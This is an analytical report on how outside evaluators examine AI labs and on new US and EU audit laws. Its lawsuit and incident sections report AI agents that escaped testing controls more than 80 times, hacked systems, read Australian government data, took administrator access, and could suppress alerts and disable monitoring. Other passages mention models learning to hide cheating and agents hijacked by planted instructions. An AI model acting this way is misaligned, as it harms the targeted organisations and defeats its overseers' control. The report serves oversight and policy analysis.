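Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, which contradicts Altman's September pledge. Most of the critics' case follows from this admission.

NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complaining that the four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She adds that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Messages can reveal doubts that never reach an official document. Anthropic let Mythos 5 read many Slack channels for its review of the Opus 5 card, but OpenAI's human assessors will not have similar access.

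Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. That proposal called for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

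Some vetting of the evaluators is reasonable because they will see trade secrets. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as grounds for screening. But a company could also use those grounds to exclude someone known for asking awkward questions. This would be harder if the company published the number of people it rejects and the reason for each rejection.

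Choosing the interviewees is more damaging, because people who know about a problem may not be on the list. If an employee who isn't on it contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something in confidence would probably go elsewhere. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Formal confirmation protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, and it commits OpenAI to a statement that others can later hold against it. But OpenAI can also keep an inconvenient remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

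OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of a standard explains why the terms differ between assessors, but not why they fall short of Altman's pledge, which didn't depend on one. Anthropic had no standard to follow either, yet it gave METR far more access a month earlier. OpenAI's promise to deepen access is more persuasive, partly because Transluce confirms that both sides intend a larger assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement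 mentioned its commitments under the White House accord on AI but not the pledge.

### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI made these agreements soon after a dispute over how its staff had dealt with evaluators. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

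Two of the three link their dismissal to such contacts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

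OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but it did not specify the breach. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and repeated the commitment to embedded assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

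Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. An employee can mistakenly believe that he removed everything sensitive, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

Either way, the dispute affects the embedded evaluators, who depend on employees to explain what a log means or mention a test that went badly. Employees at OpenAI have now seen a colleague lose his job, by his account for the way he shared such information. The three wrote that their dismissal had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. An approved list may help a little, because researchers on it have explicit permission to talk. It would help more if OpenAI also put in writing which subjects are off limits, as Anthropic has done for METR's team.

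The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreement is evidence that OpenAI did not, although METR got less than it had proposed.

### Training runs or finished agents

Embedded evaluators mostly examine how a developer trains, monitors and uses its models, rather than test a particular agent before its release. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly assessed companies rather than individual models. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing.

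Embedded evaluators can find dangers that pre-release tests miss. They could examine a model when employees first start to use it, or while training is still rewarding the wrong behaviour. They could also check a company's claims about its safeguards against its logs, which outside testers with a few days of access cannot do.

Embedded evaluators can also judge a company against its own rules. After reading METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rulebook. McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stands against that policy. This kind of check is much closer to an audit than anything Astra's outside testers did.

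A programmer deciding whether to trust a new version of Codex with a folder needs other evidence, such as how often a planted instruction succeeds with the permissions and sandbox that customers receive. None of the arrangements in the table has the stated purpose of measuring this. The summer pilot came closest, with its finding about Codex, but its public summary was too general to help a customer choose settings. Accenture's red-teaming might cover finished agents, depending on details that Anthropic was still working out in September. The announced terms also do not require evaluators to finish before a release, or let them delay one.

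Embedded work could still improve a later release. If METR finds that a training run taught a model to hide its cheating, OpenAI can correct the training before it builds a product on that model. Customers would benefit without seeing the finding, but somebody would still have to test the finished agent.

The main findings published by the start of December 2026 were the pilot's summary and METR's report on Anthropic's research. Both came from work that began before the September pledges. Transluce was due to start in December and finish in January. Apollo's work lasts four months, until about March 2027. It plans two reports, one on what the training process rewards and the other on tests, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect subversion.

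## Illinois, California, the EU and the White House: who must be audited, and when

The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there at the companies' invitation. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028 and isn't tied to release dates. California and New York require developers to disclose their risk assessments but not to let outsiders check them. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests before release, but its code is voluntary and has two broad exceptions.

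### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the Act's audit requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

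The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. HubSpot earns far more than that, but it builds Breeze on other companies' models, so the Act does not cover it. A laboratory that trained a model this large but earned less would have lighter duties and would not need an audit.

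Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with this duty and the others in the same section of the Act, and can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act.

However, the company writes much of that standard itself. The Act requires it to describe its approach to outside testers, but not to use them. A framework that promised outside tests "when available and feasible", as OpenAI's once did, would probably be enough. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a cautious legal department has a reason to keep its promises vague.

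The Act is also aimed at rare disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Wiping one company's database or sending a user's emails to a stranger would fall far below this threshold, so a developer could pass its audit even if its agent obeys one planted instruction in ten.

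Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a consulting company that also earns money by installing the developer's products. The developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

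Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material whose release would threaten security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Illinois's attorney general may request the report, but the Act guarantees only a copy with the permitted redactions. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors the right to dispute a redaction in public, a right METR has at Anthropic.

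The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the first fine, so a company might save no money by complying. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second offence make it unlikely that a company would skip the audit for this reason, but the fines alone are a weak deterrent for companies with revenues in the billions.

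### California and New York: disclosure without a compulsory audit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the two older laws, unlike Illinois's, generally rely on what developers write about themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires annual third-party audits.

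SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must cover the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Illinois adopted the same rule. A developer can lawfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved, but even that disclosure would give buyers more information than they can find about most products in the AI Agent Index.

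The Illinois Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer's employees can use an agent for months before the report is due. Illinois partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

SB 813, one of two laws about auditors that California added in September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from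 the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

The legal protection for developers who volunteered shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. One early version gave developers of certified systems a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one gave them a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This protects victims better against weak certificates, but gives developers less reason to seek certification.

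The companion law, AB 1405, regulates audits of whether a company's controls meet the requirements of California law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This is broader than the Illinois rule on financial interests. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit.

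An auditor's report under AB 1405 must list its limitations, including any material gaps in access. It goes to the audited company, which has no duty under this law to publish it.

None of these state laws requires a developer to have an audit in 2027. In September, MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicting that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right about preparations and voluntary audits.

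### The EU's code and its two exceptions

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and try to make them fail, but the Act's explanatory text accepts either internal or independent external testing, so a provider can comply without letting outsiders test anything.

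Companies may sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. These tests are part of the risk assessment that a company must complete before putting the model on the EU market.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that has already been through the process or whose risks are otherwise well understood. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and that the company knows of no difference likely to increase the risk. This could exempt many smaller, cheaper models. For example, OpenAI might argue that GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for which it reported only its own tests, are no riskier than Astra. The exception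 is sensible for a model that is weaker, but the developer makes the first comparison with its own tests.

The other exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company might make its search more likely to fail by offering evaluators too little time or unattractive terms, yet still satisfy the wording of the exception. To catch this, the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, would have to look at the terms of the call as well as its length.

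Companies send test results to the AI Office in a report on the model. They publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the American states. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. However, the fines are for breaches of the Act, not the Code, which companies can refuse to sign. Meta refused in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

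### A promise, a bill and a probe in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is legally unenforceable. A signatory could not be fined under the accord for failing to appoint an auditor.

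The accord would also be a poor substitute for the Illinois audit because it is voluntary. Illinois lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

A federal statute could meet that condition. MLex reported in September that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others had introduced a bipartisan bill in July. At the time, federal audit rules still depended on Congress passing legislation.

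An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It may end without a case, and its confirmation is not evidence that any of the companies broke the law.

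The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, even when the company made the promise voluntarily. It could try the same argument against a signatory to the accord that told customers an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had.

| Law or promise | Who is covered | Outside audit or test | Before release? | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
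| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yearly audit from 2028 | No; only a disclosure is due by release | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Largely the same companies | None; disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | Disclosure due by release | Framework and transparency report | $1 million per violation |
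| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | None; disclosure | No outside test | Framework and disclosures | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Verification bodies that apply | Voluntary | No | Yearly report to the state on methods | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Regulates audits but requires none | No | None; report goes to the audited company | Removal from the registry; referral to enforcers |
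| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Tests required, but staff may run them | Evaluation expected | Mainly to the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | Yes | Summary where needed | None for the Code itself |
| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor promised | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | None |

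### A laboratory's coding agent and a start-up's

Suppose a large laboratory finishes a new model in January 2028 and gives its own programmers a coding agent that uses it. The laboratory releases the agent to the public in March. In June, it adds a tool that lets the agent contact websites without approval.

In Illinois, the laboratory must include the January use in a summary to the state. By the March release, it must publish a transparency report that covers any outside evaluators. It must hire an auditor sometime in 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for the audit report. Customers might therefore use the agent for a year before they can find out from the audit whether the laboratory followed its own framework. If the laboratory has signed the EU Code, outsiders must evaluate the model before it goes on sale in Europe, unless an exception applies.

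The June update may not trigger any legal duty. The laboratory must publish a new report for a new model or a "substantially modified version", and it explains in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The model has not changed, even though an attacker can now use the agent to send stolen files to a website. None of these laws clearly covers this kind of change in an agent's configuration.

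Suppose a start-up with revenue of $20 million buys access to the same model and builds its own coding agent, with a terminal, a memory and access to customers' files. The three state laws do not treat the start-up as a frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the laboratory. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses could apply to the start-up if its agent did work such as screening job applicants, but the Act does not list writing software as a high-risk use.

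| Duty | Laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Disclose outside evaluators' role at release | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, in Illinois from 2028 | No |
| Outside test before release | Only as a signatory of the EU Code, with exceptions | No |
| Avoid misleading customers about safety | Yes | Yes, under general consumer law |

If the start-up fine-tuned the laboratory's model, meaning trained it further, it might arguably become a frontier developer, because Illinois counts the computing power of the original training run together with that of later modifications. It would still be too small for the audit and would have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

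Illinois will therefore require an audit of the laboratory but not of the start-up, even though the start-up's permissions and sandbox determine what happens on the customer's machine. SB 813 is slightly better because it covers any "AI system or model", not just those of frontier developers. A start-up could ask a verification organisation to assess its finished agent, but no law would make it do so.

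### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tested its models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one of them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

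The other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Nuisance cases more often concern problems such as pollution or blocked roads, so the state will have to persuade the court that a way of testing software can also be a public nuisance.

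According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number shows that agents often left their limits, but not how often they harmed anyone.

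California also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, part of the state's case relies on facts that OpenAI chose to publish.

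Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

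If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. But the court order is probably the more important remedy, since it could impose the kind of containment that no statute yet requires.

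OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so his complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant is reasonable, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were untrue.

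The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta's office says the scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When the office served a subpoena earlier in the autumn, Pusateri said OpenAI would provide information about the attack and its response. No court has ruled on the allegations, and they may fail.

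### Safety statements as evidence, and the position of a silent developer

Nobody has yet settled how well a developer must contain an agent under test, so it is hard to prove that a particular test was careless. A claim about misleading statements partly avoids this problem, because the state has to show what the company told the public, what was really happening, and that people were likely to be misled.

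CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Lawyers can check the claim of constant oversight against records of who was watching on a given night, which alerts the monitors raised and how long it took anyone to respond. A judge can decide whether those records match the claim without deciding what an ideal sandbox looks like.

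Vaguer statements are harder to use because courts often dismiss them as ordinary sales talk. Florida is testing how far such a statement can support a case in its suit against OpenAI. The suit is mainly about harm from ChatGPT, but it also alleges deceptive practices and a public nuisance. According to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, its first page quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and adds the footnote "Not so". That phrase will probably be harder for Florida to prove false than a specific promise of constant oversight would be for California.

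If the start-up in the example never mentions outside tests, a customer can hardly claim that it lied about them. A customer who suffered damage could still sue for negligence, and the lack of any test might help to show carelessness. Silence can also mislead if it leaves a false impression. A company that advertised its agent as secure while keeping a report of successful hijackings private would be in a much weaker position than one that had made no claim.

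The current rules therefore put candid developers at some disadvantage. OpenAI counted and reported its losses of control, and the attorney general used the count against it. A company that never searched its logs would have had no number to report. Courts and regulators could still hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did, but treat prompt, voluntary disclosure as a reason for lower penalties.

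The state laws require the largest developers to publish information, so those developers gain less by staying silent. The start-up has no comparable duty. Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a company that honestly misjudged its model.

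Illinois protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the Act to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so a researcher dismissed for talking to METR, as Korbak says he was, could not clearly rely on this protection.

### The 84 days before OpenAI told Australia

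The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. This is probably the breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to the TechRadar commentary, OpenAI took 84 days to report that breach to Australia. If the 84 days run from the breach itself, OpenAI reported it between 24 August and 22 September, at least a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack.

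The 84-day total doesn't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach and how much came after. If OpenAI knew in June, it left a government unaware for almost three months. It may instead have found the breach in late August while searching old logs, in which case it may have reported quickly and the main failure was in its monitoring. Pusateri said in the autumn that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations.

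The new state laws would probably not have made the warning come sooner. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. But the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Reading data from a government portal would usually meet neither test. Even if an incident did qualify, the report would go to Illinois officials, who have no duty under the Act to tell the victim.

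A simpler rule would require a developer to tell the owner of any system its agent entered without permission, within a fixed number of days of finding out. The owner could then change passwords and check what the agent had copied. The rule would not help with breaches that nobody discovers, so it would work best with a duty to keep and search the logs.

### Should audits be compulsory yet?

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that the methods are immature and there are too few qualified auditors. At a hearing in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because objective standards were lacking, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary. The rules partly allow for these problems. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate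 standards are available", and the EU Code excuses companies that cannot find an evaluator. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI.

Requiring audits too early could do harm. An inexperienced auditor might approve a badly run company, whose customers would then take more risks than they would have without the audit. Compulsory tests of dangerous models could also be unsafe if evaluators run them badly. Even Irregular, an established evaluator, left an internet connection open. More evaluators working to legal deadlines would create more places where an agent could escape.

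Supporters of AI audits, including the legislator who introduced AB 1405, compare them with financial audits (California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, 2025). History partly supports the comparison. The United States required listed companies to have audited accounts in the 1930s, before the accounting profession had adopted a general set of auditing standards. The requirement gave auditors steady work and a reason to agree on methods. However, accountants already had centuries of bookkeeping practice to build on, while evaluators of AI agents have only a few years.

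Auditing a company's compliance requires less scientific knowledge than testing a model. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitors were switched on, and who approved a release despite a warning, all without knowing how to measure deception. Because the auditor can read records without running the agent, there is also much less danger of the agent escaping. The shortage of auditors is less serious if the duty covers only the few companies above the Illinois thresholds, but it would be severe if legislators required the same audit for each of the hundreds of agents on the market.

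The objection is therefore much weaker against the Illinois audit than against a rule that outsiders must approve every agent before release. But a company can pass a compliance audit by following a poor framework, and the audit will not measure how often planted instructions hijack the finished product. Legislators could get some of that information now by requiring every maker of an agent that runs code to state at release whether outsiders tested it, which tools and permissions they tested, and when they finished. A maker could answer in a page without hiring an auditor, and the answers would be specific enough for a court to check whether they were false.
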